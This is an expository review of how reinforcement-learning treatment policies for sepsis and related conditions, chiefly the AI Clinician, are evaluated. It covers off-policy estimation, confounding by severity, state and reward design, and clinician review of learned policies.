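# Expert Clinical Review of Treatment Policies Learned by Reinforcement Learning

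## Learned treatment policies and what statistical evaluation leaves unchecked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions whose results may appear only later. Medical researchers use it to derive a policy, a rule that selects a treatment based on a patient's recorded condition, from the records of previously treated patients. Because developers can't freely test the policy on patients, they use the records to estimate how patients would have fared under it, and these estimates can be badly wrong. Researchers therefore also ask clinicians to examine how the developers framed the problem, what the policy recommends and to whom, and which patients the favourable estimates are based on.

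Most of the published work concerns sepsis, an infection that has led to life-threatening organ dysfunction. As *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes, intensive-care staff treat the infection with antibiotics or antivirals, give intravenous fluids to keep the patient's fluid balance right, and use vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Decades of research have not settled how much fluid and vasopressor to give, or when to start them. Excess fluid can collect in the tissues and harm organs later, and a patient whose blood pressure improves within hours may still die within three months. The problem attracted reinforcement learning researchers because clinicians repeat the dosing decision every few hours but learn only much later whether the patient survived.

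### States, actions and rewards in the AI Clinician

The most examined policy of this kind is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, derived the policy from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of de identified intensive-care records from one Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis in each admission into 4-hour steps, each with 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and urine output. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps from all patients into 750 groups with similar readings. Each group is a state, and the model does not distinguish between patients in the same state.

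An action is the treatment that the patient received during the step. The developers divided fluid volume and vasopressor dose into five levels each (none, and the four quartiles of the doses in the records), giving 25 possible actions. The reward, which scores the result, is zero until the end of the record, when it is +100 if the patient survived 90 days and −100 if the patient died. A trajectory is one patient's sequence of states, actions and rewards.

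A transition table gives the probability that a patient in one state who receives a given action will be in another state four hours later. The developers filled the table by counting transitions and dropped those that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy could choose only among doses that clinicians gave fairly often. The probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. A patient who has been deteriorating for a day therefore has the same odds as one who has just arrived with the same readings, except to the extent that the 48 variables record the difference.

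The value of a policy π is the total reward to expect from following it, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

$$V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_t\right]$$

The AI Clinician's developers set the discount factor γ at 0.99, so that a late death counts almost as heavily as an early one. Their algorithm started from an arbitrary policy, computed the value of every state under it, switched each state to the action with the highest expected value, and repeated this until the policy stopped changing. The resulting policy is deterministic, with a single dose combination for each state. The developers then applied it to 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians had given, and patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. The algorithm derived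 these recommendations from counts of what followed each action in each state in the records, without a model of physiology.

### Estimating value from other people's decisions

The direct way to learn whether patients do better under a policy is to treat many of them by it and average the results. Off-policy evaluation is the substitute, and it means estimating how a policy would perform from records produced under a different one. In hospital data the different one is the behaviour policy, the treatment pattern of the clinicians who made the recorded decisions. Sepsis researchers have relied heavily on weighted importance sampling, which gives large weights to patients whose clinicians happened to do what the learned policy would have recommended, and small weights or none to the rest. For patient *i* with total reward $R_i$, the weight and the estimate are

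$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi_e(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},\qquad \hat V_{\mathrm{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $\pi_e$ is the probability of the recorded action under the policy that one wants to evaluate and $\pi_b$ its probability under the behaviour policy. If clinicians gave a certain dose to one patient in five in some state, and the learned policy always gives it, the ratio for that step is 5. One patient stands in for five. Division by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within the range of rewards that patients actually had, at the price of some bias.

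Because a few patients can carry most of the weight, the estimate needs a companion figure. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information as the reweighted records do:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals the full number of patients when all weights are the same and falls to 1 when a single patient dominates.

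Long courses of treatment cause trouble because each patient's weight is a product over time steps. Suppose a deterministic policy agrees with the clinicians with probability 0.8 at every step. The chance of agreement across all 20 steps of a course is 0.8 to the power 20, or about 1.2%. Of 1,000 patients, about 12 would keep a nonzero weight, and the other 988 would have a weight of zero because their clinicians chose a different dose at least once. The assumed agreement of 0.8 is also high. Under a fairly tight definition of a match, patients in the AI Clinician's test hospitals received its suggested fluid dose 36% of the time and its suggested vasopressor dose 58% of the time.

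Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured the loss on MIMIC-III sepsis patients, with much the same states and actions. Of the 3,855 patients in their test set, on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 time steps (about fifteen hours), against 13 steps for the whole cohort. Even a policy that always gave the clinicians' most frequent dose, the closest a deterministic policy can come to ordinary practice, kept only 167 patients, with stays of 6 steps. These counts are upper bounds on $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$, which cannot exceed the number of non-zero weights. The estimate for long and complicated sepsis therefore depended on a few patients with short stays.

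The AI Clinician's developers knew of this difficulty and softened their policy before evaluating it, giving the recommended action a probability of 99% and dividing the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. Every trajectory then has some weight, but those that depart from the policy contribute little to the estimate. If the 1% is divided evenly, one step at which the clinician's dose differs from the recommendation cuts the patient's weight about 2,400-fold compared with a step at which the two match, assuming clinicians give both doses equally often.

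By this method, the AI Clinician scored a median of 84.5 in the test hospitals and the clinicians 56.9. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough formula for converting such scores to mortality. For a reward of ±100, value is about $\gamma^{T}(100-200m)$, where *m* is mortality and *T* is the average number of steps. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the reply to critics by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), reports 14.4 steps for their data. Using that figure for *T*, the clinicians' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% hospital mortality recorded in the test hospitals, and the policy's 84.5 corresponds to between 1% and 2%. The conversion ignores differences in length of stay between survivors and others, so the exact figure is unreliable. But better dosing of two familiar kinds of treatment would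 have to prevent about nine in ten sepsis deaths, when by the developers' own account a decade or more of attempts at new treatments had failed to lower mortality, so a reviewer should first suspect the estimate.

Narrow confidence intervals do not remove the suspicion. The developers obtained theirs by bootstrapping, which repeats the estimate on random resamples of the same patients and so cannot add patients missing from the data. They warned that the intervals might be biased. They also picked the final policy from 500 candidates by its lower confidence bound, which favours candidates whose estimates are high by chance on the selection data, although testing on separate hospitals offers some protection against that. When they held the policy fixed and varied their estimate of how clinicians behave, the policy's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4% of runs.

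### When severity drives both treatment and outcome

More patients would help with a small effective sample but would not remove confounding. Confounding is the distortion that arises when something affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, as severity of illness does in almost every intensive-care record. A hypothetical example with one decision, whether to treat, shows how large the error can be. Clinicians treat 90% of 1,000 severe patients and 10% of 1,000 mild patients.

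| Group | Clinicians' choice | Patients | Mortality | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Treat | 900 | 40% | 360 |
| Severe | Do not treat | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Mild | Treat | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| Mild | Do not treat | 900 | 5% | 45 |

Treatment lowers the risk of death by a fifth in both groups. An analyst who ignores severity pools them, finds 95 deaths among the 1,000 untreated patients and 364 among the 1,000 treated patients, and estimates mortality at 9.5% under "never treat" and 36.4% under "always treat". In fact, if nobody received treatment, 500 severe and 50 mild patients would die, or 27.5% of all 2,000. If everybody received it, 400 severe and 40 mild patients would die, or 22%. The pooled estimates therefore rank the two policies in the wrong order, and an algorithm that learned from them would learn to recommend no treatment.

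The error comes from the weights. When the state omits severity, clinicians appear to withhold treatment from half of all patients at random, so each untreated patient gets a weight of 2. When the state includes severity, an untreated severe patient gets a weight of 10, because clinicians left only one in ten severe patients untreated, and an untreated mild patient gets about 1.1. The weighted mortality is then the correct 27.5%. The effective sample size is 360 for this estimate and 1,000 for the wrong one, so a team that looked only at effective sample size would have preferred the wrong estimate.

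The correction works if the record contains the severity that the clinicians saw and the compression into states preserves that information, but neither is safe to assume. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, the core problem of the acute-care studies is that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons the record only partly captures. No statistical test can establish that the data contain all confounders. Gottesman and colleagues say that someone with knowledge of the disease has to make that case. The AI Clinician's developers made one such judgement when they excluded patients from whom clinicians had withdrawn treatment as futile. They identified these as patients who had been on vasopressors, came off them at the end of the data window and died within 24 hours. An analyst without clinical knowledge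 could easily have read these records as evidence about the effects of stopping vasopressors too early.

Grouping patients into clusters also makes the learned policy unstable. Gottesman and colleagues grouped their patients into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the procedure four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters instead of 100, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Policies that disagree this often cannot all be right about the same patients, and the clustering gives no basis for choosing among them.

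### The policy of giving no drugs

Real sepsis records produced a problem similar to the one in the invented example. Gottesman and colleagues compared four policies: the learned one, the clinicians' own, a random one, and one that never gives fluids or vasopressors. Unweighted importance sampling gave estimates that varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of ±100. A weighted version gave believable estimates, but the no-treatment policy seemed to outperform the rest. Its estimate used only patients who received neither treatment at any step, and these patients were at low risk. Another estimator, which adds a predictive model to steady the weights, rated the learned policy above the clinicians' policy, but this lead disappeared when they used the version without the model.

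A public dispute over the AI Clinician concerned the same point. Within months of the result's publication, Jeter and colleagues (2019) questioned it in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, observing among other things that "for most of the realizations, the zero-drug policy outperforms the clinician policy." Komorowski and colleagues agreed, and replied that this happens because the estimate for a zero-drug policy discards every patient who received a drug and so evaluates only the healthiest. They denied that their own policy benefited from the same bias, arguing that a policy shaped by it would recommend no drugs at all, whereas theirs recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give.

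The explanation is right, but it is also an admission that the method can rank a plainly bad policy above the clinicians' because of which patients it keeps in the evaluation. The defence is weaker. The AI Clinician's vasopressor recommendations show that it did not simply learn to leave patients untreated. They do not show which patients received most of the weight in the estimate of 84.5, or whether those patients were typical of people with sepsis. As the reply acknowledges, little can be inferred about either policy where the two differ.

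In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time, which the developers offered as proof that the policy avoids rare decisions. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, clinicians had chosen it at most 5% of the time. The developers also used their model to simulate 2.5 million trajectories under the clinicians' policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%. The two figures agree well, but they test the model only on the treatment that patients received.

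The reply fairly criticizes Jeter and colleagues' attempt at reproduction, which could neither confirm nor refute the original figures because it used a different model and 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. The two sides held similar views on whether the system was ready for use. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that it was nowhere near ready to direct drug doses and would need prospective testing.

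### Plots of mortality against disagreement

Instead of using weights, some researchers plot mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. If the curve is U-shaped, with its lowest point at a gap of zero, patients seem to do best when their clinicians agree with the policy. The AI Clinician paper included such plots, and its abstract reported that mortality was lowest where the actual doses matched the recommended ones.

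Some months earlier, Gottesman and colleagues had drawn the same kind of curve for their own learned policy and for two policies that no one would defend, one that picks doses at random and one that never treats. All three policies produced U-shaped curves, and those for vasopressors were indistinguishable.

Under the never-treat policy, the gap is simply the dose the patient received. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap. The other policies produce similar curves because of how researchers divide the doses. A few patients receive very large amounts and most receive little, so the typical dose in every quartile but the top one is close to zero on the scale of the plot. Unless a policy recommends the highest dose, the gap is again roughly the dose the patient received. Finding the lowest mortality at a gap of zero therefore gives a reviewer almost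 no information about the policy. Gottesman and colleagues advise against such measures and prefer that clinicians check whether the recommendations are plausible.

Three of the AI Clinician's own developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote the 2018 paper that contained these warnings. Its advice was to keep policies close to what clinicians already do, to inspect the distribution of the weights, and to check that the effective sample is large enough before drawing conclusions.

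### Severity inside the reward

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows another way confounding can occur despite these precautions. The study used data from a Korean registry on 44,894 patients admitted since 2018 to learn policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke. The policies chose among six drug strategies, such as two antiplatelet drugs or an anticoagulant with a statin. The reward was based mainly on a seven-level disability scale, scored three months after the stroke.

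Importance sampling was unusable because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the cohort, or about 94 patients. Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the total reward from each state and action if clinicians followed the policy from then on, and so needs no product of weights. It showed a gain over the physicians of 0.0069, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). With an added penalty for early neurological decline, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167 in these units, so even the larger gain is small, but its p-value would have been acceptable in most journals. The E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a result away, would have been acceptable too. It was 18.37, which looks very robust.

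Rhee then trained another model to predict each patient's disability from data recorded before treatment, and its predictions accounted for 70% of the variation. Subtracting the predicted part made the reward measure whether a patient did better or worse than expected, rather than how sick the patient was on arrival. When Rhee also corrected the penalty for early decline this way, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). In the 35,744 patients with a one-year follow-up, a gain of 0.0133 became a loss of 0.0004. The E-value did not reveal this problem because it concerns confounders missing from the record, whereas severity was in the record and affected the result through the reward.

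The study has limits that matter for sepsis. Its decision process has only two steps, and 98.3% of the patient features do not change between them, so it hardly tests long sequences of decisions. The subtraction may also remove some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's more cautious estimate. And the hospitals followed guidelines so closely that any policy had little room to improve on existing care. The same mechanism still applies to the AI Clinician, because its reward is also a raw outcome, 90-day survival, which depends heavily on how ill the patient was to begin with. Rhee also found that a learning algorithm's value estimates for its own policy were 5 to 131 times those from fitted Q-evaluation, which is a good reason not to accept such estimates as evidence.

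Gottesman and colleagues' 2019 guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare list seven evaluation pitfalls by Rhee's count, including ill-chosen off-policy methods and too little analysis of confounding. According to Rhee, three highly cited clinical papers, including the AI Clinician paper, report neither fitted Q-evaluation nor an effective sample size.

### Evaluation in 2026, and the questions it does not reach

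Weighted importance sampling remains in use despite these criticisms. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses it to estimate its policy's value on 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor database, with 10,000 bootstrap samples for the confidence interval. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which plans sepsis treatment using a patient simulator, acknowledges the method's high variance but keeps it for comparison with earlier work. It also evaluates its policy in the simulator, which avoids the weights but is only as good as the simulator's imitation of patients.

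Newer methods aim to limit policies to treatments that can be evaluated from the records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) notes that imitating clinicians stays close to the evidence but ignores outcomes, while maximising value drifts towards treatments that cannot be verified from the records. Its language-model policy assigns explicit probabilities to treatments so that off-policy evaluation is possible. The policy writes its rationale after choosing the treatment, so even a persuasive rationale gives a clinician little information about why it chose the dose.

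All these estimators take the chosen states, actions and rewards as given, so they do not detect faults in those choices. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, note that most sepsis studies have kept the established set-up, with its 4-hour steps. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, found that policies trained on such fixed schedules adapt poorly when decisions come at irregular times. Evaluation on records divided into the same fixed steps could not detect this weakness. Gottesman and colleagues found a different fault, in the choice of actions. Their algorithm controlled only intubation and recommended it far more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. When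 the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the choices, the algorithm stopped recommending intubation too often.

A model's predictions can be right on average even if its simulated patients follow courses that would not occur on a ward. A policy can also give clinically wrong advice and still score well on the usual measures. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) reports that a standard measure of error missed faults that appeared only when the researchers altered patients' physiology and compared the response with clinical guidelines.

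In perhaps the clearest case, reported by Gottesman and colleagues, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm favoured an option that almost nobody had tried. A statistician checking the calculation would find no error, but an intensive-care physician reading the recommendation next to the patient's chart can see at once that it makes little clinical sense.

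## Reviewing the problem set-up and the policy as a whole

A fault in the set-up affects every recommendation the policy makes, so a reviewing team should examine the set-up before it judges any single dose. Before the algorithm runs, the developers decide which patients to include, what to record about them, which treatments to offer, how often to decide and what to count as success. Clinicians can judge these choices without knowing reinforcement learning if someone phrases each one as a question about patients.

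Much of what is known about clinicians' objections comes from *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. The study rebuilt the AI Clinician on data from 18,143 patients in MIMIC-IV and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding on treatment for four patients, three of them with the policy's advice. It mainly examined how clinicians use such advice, but the participants also criticized how the developers had framed the problem.

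### Questions for clinicians about the set-up

The review team should check whether the patients in the records are the ones who would receive the advice. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) wanted well-documented cases, so they kept only intensive-care stays of between 12 hours and 21 days that had a discharge summary. But staff cannot know in the first hour how long a patient will stay, and the data omit patients who die within 12 hours, although a policy in use would advise on them too. Developers should define the cohort by information that staff have when the advice would appear. Where an exclusion is unavoidable, they should report how many patients it removes and how many of those died. The team should also ask how the developers handled records that stop before the outcome, since simulated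 patient courses can reveal errors in that handling.

To review the state variables, it helps to ask clinicians what they would look at or do before choosing a dose. Eleven of the 24 clinicians volunteered that they would gather more information at the bedside, either by raising the patient's legs to see whether the circulation responds to extra fluid or by using ultrasound. Three mentioned how ill the patient looks. None of this information was in the data, and the participants trusted it more than anything that was. The treating clinicians in the records presumably had such findings too, so their absence from the data causes confounding and also leaves a gap in the policy's advice. If an ultrasound report or a nursing note contains the finding, the developers can add it. Otherwise, they can have the policy recommend the bedside test first, or withhold its fluid dose recommendation where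 the decision depends on the result.

The omission of past treatment is easier to fix. Lu, Shahn and colleagues point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* that three earlier sepsis studies using neural networks left it out of the state. Without it, a patient who has received six litres of fluid looks the same as one with the same readings who has received none, although the next litre is more dangerous for the first. Adding the cumulative dose of each drug to the state distinguishes the two.

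The team should ask whether a clinician could order each action, and ever would. In the rebuilt AI Clinician, the third of five fluid levels was 75 mL over four hours. One participant had never ordered so little and compared it to "sprinkling water on her". Sepsis guidelines suggest about 30 mL per kilogram of body weight, or 2,100 mL for a 70 kg patient. The level was probably so low because the levels are quartiles of the recorded doses and most four-hour steps contain little fluid. Clinicians should set the boundaries at doses they actually order, and the developers should then check that the records hold enough patients at each level. The team could instead define each action as a change in treatment, as the study's own response form did. Its only options were to start or increase a treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it alone, which is closer to how clinicians make these decisions.

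The question about the time step is how long the clinician would commit to a treatment before reassessing the patient. Participants found four hours suitable for following a patient's course and for making decisions about fairly stable patients, but four would not commit to a riskier decision for that long. One described giving a quick dose of fluid and checking its effect within an hour or two. Several responded to the long step by waiting to agree with a recommendation, which may cancel the benefit of early advice.

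A long step can also mix up cause and effect. Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 55, the clinician starts a vasopressor after an hour, and the pressure is 75 for the rest of the step. The average over four hours is 70, so the data make it look as if the clinician treated a patient whose pressure was already acceptable. Lu and colleagues avoided this by ending the step at the moment of treatment and moving later measurements into the next one. They also used one-hour steps. However, shorter steps require estimates for many more decisions from the same patients, and the learned policy can become unstable.

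Clinicians can help check the reward by comparing two patients' courses and saying which went better, so the team can see whether the reward ranks them the same way. The AI Clinician's reward gives a survivor who leaves hospital dependent on dialysis the same score as one who goes home in good health. Rewards based on a single reading can fail differently. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, warn that a bonus for keeping mean blood pressure between 70 and 80 would encourage any treatment that raises the pressure, whether or not the patient benefits. Comparing a few dozen pairs of patients, chosen to include awkward cases, would show the developers which outcomes their reward leaves out. They could then add those outcomes and learn the policy again to see whether the change matters.

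### How far defensible choices change the policy

Clinicians will often find more than one way to set up the problem acceptable. Lu and colleagues measured how much the developers' choice among them affects the learned policy. They trained a neural network on 7,956 MIMIC-III sepsis patients to estimate the value of each of 25 dose combinations, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. The baseline used one-hour steps, included past treatment and rewarded an immediate fall in the predicted risk of death within 30 days. Because they distrusted off-policy estimates, they compared the policies by how often each recommended each dose.

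| Version | No vasopressor | No fluid | Highest fluid level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, 1-hour steps | 84% | 60% | 10% |
| Baseline policy | 40% | 68% | 13% |
| Baseline, range over five random seeds | 27–48% | 61–75% | 6–14% |
| Different encoder for patient history | 23% | 61% | 8% |
| No past treatment in the state | 0% | under 0.1% | 38% |
| Clinicians, 4-hour steps | 74% | 51% | 13% |
| Policy, 4-hour steps | 29% | 32% | 32% |

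Leaving past treatment out of the state had the largest effect. The policy then recommended a vasopressor at every step, which is plainly harmful. Lu and colleagues say this happens because clinicians hold back when a patient has already had a lot of treatment, and such patients also do worse. If the state omits the earlier treatment, holding back appears to cause the bad outcome.

With four-hour steps, the policy gave the highest fluid level more than twice as often as with shorter steps. Clinicians' figures also change, because a longer step is more likely to contain a dose, but they change much less. The size of the effect on vasopressors is less certain, because the paper's text reports a 40% increase in steps with a vasopressor, while its appendix shows a rise from 60% of steps to 71%.

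Changing the reward also made the policy more aggressive. Lu and colleagues tried rewards that combined one-year survival with organ function at the end of the stay. Under one of these rewards, the policy gave the highest fluid level 40% of the time, compared with 13% for the baseline. These policies also varied more between random seeds. Part of the difference may be because the researchers stopped training earlier for the long-term rewards to prevent overfitting.

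The results for the encoder and the random seed are harder to act on. The encoder is the network that compresses a patient's history into a state. Lu and colleagues compared two common designs and found no clinical or statistical reason to prefer either. The seed only sets the network's starting weights, yet the share of steps with the lowest vasopressor dose ranged from 5% to 34% across five seeds. These policies had similar estimated values, so the estimates were no help in choosing among them. The table probably understates the disagreement, since two policies can recommend each dose equally often but to different patients.

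A team that receives one finished policy can't see any of this. It should ask the developers to retrain under each alternative that the clinicians found acceptable, using several seeds, and to show the resulting doses side by side. The developers should also split the doses by severity, because totals can hide differences from physicians that run in opposite directions for mild and severe cases. For patients with little organ failure, Lu and colleagues' policies were five to seven times more likely than physicians to give vasopressors, but for the sickest patients they rarely gave the high doses that physicians commonly use.

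Lu and colleagues suggest finding situations in which policies from many different settings agree, and asking experts to assess only those recommendations. This agreement rules out recommendations that result from a particular random seed or encoder, but it doesn't rule out confounding, which would bias all the policies in the same direction.

### Reducing a policy to a few decisions

Even a stable policy is hard to read as a whole. The AI Clinician's policy covers 750 states, and a neural network policy has no list of states to read through. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) made a policy readable by restricting it to situations in which clinicians already disagree. They used 15,653 MIMIC-III stays with low blood pressure, divided them into one-hour steps, and limited treatment to four options: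 nothing, fluids, a vasopressor, or both.

They first used 123 variables, including past treatment, to fit a measure of how similar physicians would consider two patients to be. Next they looked for groups of similar patients, all with a mean blood pressure below 65, in which clinicians had chosen different treatments. They called such a group a decision region, and kept it only if at least two of the treatments had each been given to more than 10 patients. This reduced 102,844 time points to 19 regions.

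They then rewrote each patient's course as a sequence of visits to these regions. They used these sequences to estimate where patients went after each treatment, and computed the best treatment for each region. The policy follows usual practice outside the regions. A simple exact algorithm is enough for so few states, so the result of this stage does not depend on a random seed.

The researchers repeated the last step with three rewards, based on blood pressure, predicted mortality and final survival. They showed the three policies beside current practice in one chart, with 19 regions and four treatments. Other charts showed the average readings in each region, how those readings changed after each treatment, and which region patients tended to enter next. A clinician can therefore read a recommendation, see what sort of patient it concerns and check what happened to such patients.

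Zhang and colleagues reviewed the charts themselves and found some recommendations sensible and others odd. In region 2, blood pressure was only slightly low and most other readings were unremarkable. Clinicians tended to give a vasopressor, as did the policy with the blood-pressure reward, but the two policies with mortality-based rewards recommended no treatment. The policies disagree because only the blood-pressure reward directly favors raising the pressure. Clinicians can decide which aim is right for such patients without further statistics.

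Regions 6 and 7 were more worrying. Patients there had already received high doses of vasopressors, and in region 6 a lot of fluid, along with high levels of oxygen. Clinicians often held back fluids, probably for fear of fluid in the lungs, but the learned policies recommended both fluids and vasopressors. Patients in regions 17 and 18 had the lowest blood pressures, and the policies with the blood-pressure and mortality rewards recommended no treatment for them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been beyond help, so treatment made little difference. Confounding would produce the same recommendation if, within a region, clinicians treated the sickest patients and the 123 variables did not capture how sick they were. The chart cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the team can use it to choose which patients' records to review.

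Reviewing individual patients revealed another possible fault. Two of the researchers' three example patients were probably hypotensive because of sedation for intubation, a common and often brief cause. A team that noticed this should ask whether the regions mix such patients with others whose blood pressure is falling because of infection.

The framework also helps with evaluation. The policy changes practice only inside the regions, so most of a patient's course hardly affects that patient's importance sampling weight. The effective sample size was between 705 and 785 for the learned policies, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Earlier policies for the same problem had effective sample sizes of a few hundred at most.

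Keeping the policy readable limits it in several ways. It gives no doses and does not choose between drugs. It offers nothing new where clinicians all do the same thing, even if they are all wrong. A region may also be based on little more than 20 patients. The regions depend strongly on the variables, which the researchers revised over several rounds with clinicians' help. The estimated gain over current practice rose from 0.15 to 0.37 during these revisions, and the researchers took this as a sign that the feedback worked. However, a team that scores every revision on the same patients also selects for lucky results. The clinicians who shaped the regions should not be the only ones who approve them.

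### Policies that return several treatments

A policy can also keep all its states and be less definite about the treatment. Tang and colleagues proposed this in 2020, with policies that return a set of near-equivalent treatments and leave the choice among them to the clinician. If $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of giving treatment *a* in state *s* and choosing the best treatments afterwards, a simple version of such a set is

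$$A_\varepsilon(s)=\{a : Q(s,a)\ge \max_{a'}Q(s,a')-\varepsilon\}$$

If four doses have estimated values of 62, 61.5, 61.2 and 40, and the margin ε is 1, the policy offers the first three. A conventional policy would recommend only the first, although the data barely distinguish it from the next two.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* displayed the AI Clinician's values for all 25 actions and found that it often rated several treatments about equally. The paper therefore tested a chart of five treatments, ranked by estimated value and coloured by how often clinicians had given each one. A reviewer who sees only a single dose would take it for a firm recommendation. The chart shows the reviewer when the model barely distinguishes that dose from the alternatives, and when few patients received it.

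A policy that recommends a set of treatments is harder to evaluate than one that recommends a single treatment. Off-policy evaluation needs the probability of each treatment, so someone must specify how clinicians would choose within the set, and may get this wrong. Small losses can also add up. With a margin of 1 point, a patient who got the worst permitted treatment at each of 14 steps could lose about 13 points of value. By the rough conversion given earlier for the AI Clinician, that is between seven and eight percentage points of mortality. The developers can guard against this by computing the values assuming that later choices will also come from the sets and may be the worst in them.

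Larger sets also raise concordance without making a policy any better. A policy that offers ten of 25 treatments will match clinicians more often than one that offers a single treatment. A team comparing policies should therefore ask for the average set size along with the match rate. It should also look for sets that contain clinically opposed treatments, such as a large fluid dose and no fluid. Such a set might mean that the choice doesn't matter for these patients. It might equally mean that the state combines patients who need fluid with patients whom it would harm, and the first cause to suspect is bedside findings missing from the data.

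### Rewards drawn from discharge summaries

Clinicians find it hard to define a good outcome with a formula, so some recent work derives the reward from their existing notes. Tan and colleagues had a language model read the discharge summaries of MIMIC-IV sepsis patients and score each hospital course from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 are for patients who died, and 3 to 5 are for survivors, with 5 indicating a good recovery. A second score, from 0 to 1, measures how informative the summary is about sepsis treatment.

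The next step turns the scores into a reward for each dose. A neural network assigns a reward to every step of a patient's record, and $R_i$ is the sum for patient *i*. The researchers trained it on pairs of patients, using the model

$$P(i \text{ better than } j)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

so that patients with higher scores receive higher totals. Pairs count for more when their scores are further apart and when both summaries are informative.

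Three clinicians, all co-authors, independently scored 150 of the summaries. They agreed with the language model nearly as closely as they agreed with one another (weighted kappa 0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect). But weighted kappa penalises large disagreements most, and part of the agreement is easy to reach because any reader can tell from a summary whether the patient died. Measuring agreement separately for patients who survived and patients who died would be a harder test.

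Clinicians would still have much to check even if agreement on the scores were perfect. The summary describes the whole hospital stay, but the treatment record covers at most 72 hours around the diagnosis of sepsis, so a complication on day 12 can lower the reward for doses given on day 1. The relevance score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The instructions to the language model also contain clinical judgements that deserve review. They score sudden, early deaths lower than slow or inevitable ones. A reward learned from this scale will be higher for a course that ends in a prolonged death than for one that ends in a quick death, and not every clinician or family would agree with that ranking. The instructions also tell the model to score the absolute quality of the outcome, and they count poor health before admission among the signs of an inevitable death. Severity on arrival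 therefore affects the reward, as it did in Rhee's stroke study.

The scores apply to whole courses of treatment, and the network alone determines how the credit is divided among the steps, so two networks could reproduce the same totals but reward different doses. Tan and colleagues map the learned reward for every combination of fluid and vasopressor at three levels of severity. The reward penalises high doses in patients with mild organ failure and favours moderate doses over minimal ones in the most severe cases. Clinicians can check such a map directly, and should also ask for one for patients with heart or kidney failure, for whom fluid is particularly risky.

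The reported benefits need similar care. Tan and colleagues compared patients by how far their treatment departed from the policy's recommendations, after adjusting for age, severity and several other factors. Larger departures were associated with slower recovery and heavier drug use. But the policy recommends little treatment for milder cases, so for these patients a large departure mostly means a large dose, and the link with heavier drug use partly follows from how departure is measured. The researchers included a random policy as a control, which showed weak or inconsistent associations. A never-treat policy, like the one Gottesman and colleagues plotted, would have been a stronger test.

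### Rewards written as code by a language model

Xu and colleagues use language models earlier in the process, to write the reward. The model receives summary statistics for each variable and picks the variables that matter for the disease, giving a reason for each. The researchers repeat this several times, keep the variables picked in most runs, and check the list and the reasons with clinicians. The model then writes several candidate reward functions as code, and an automatic procedure selects one by how well it tracks patient outcomes, the freshness of the measurements and the efficiency of treatment.

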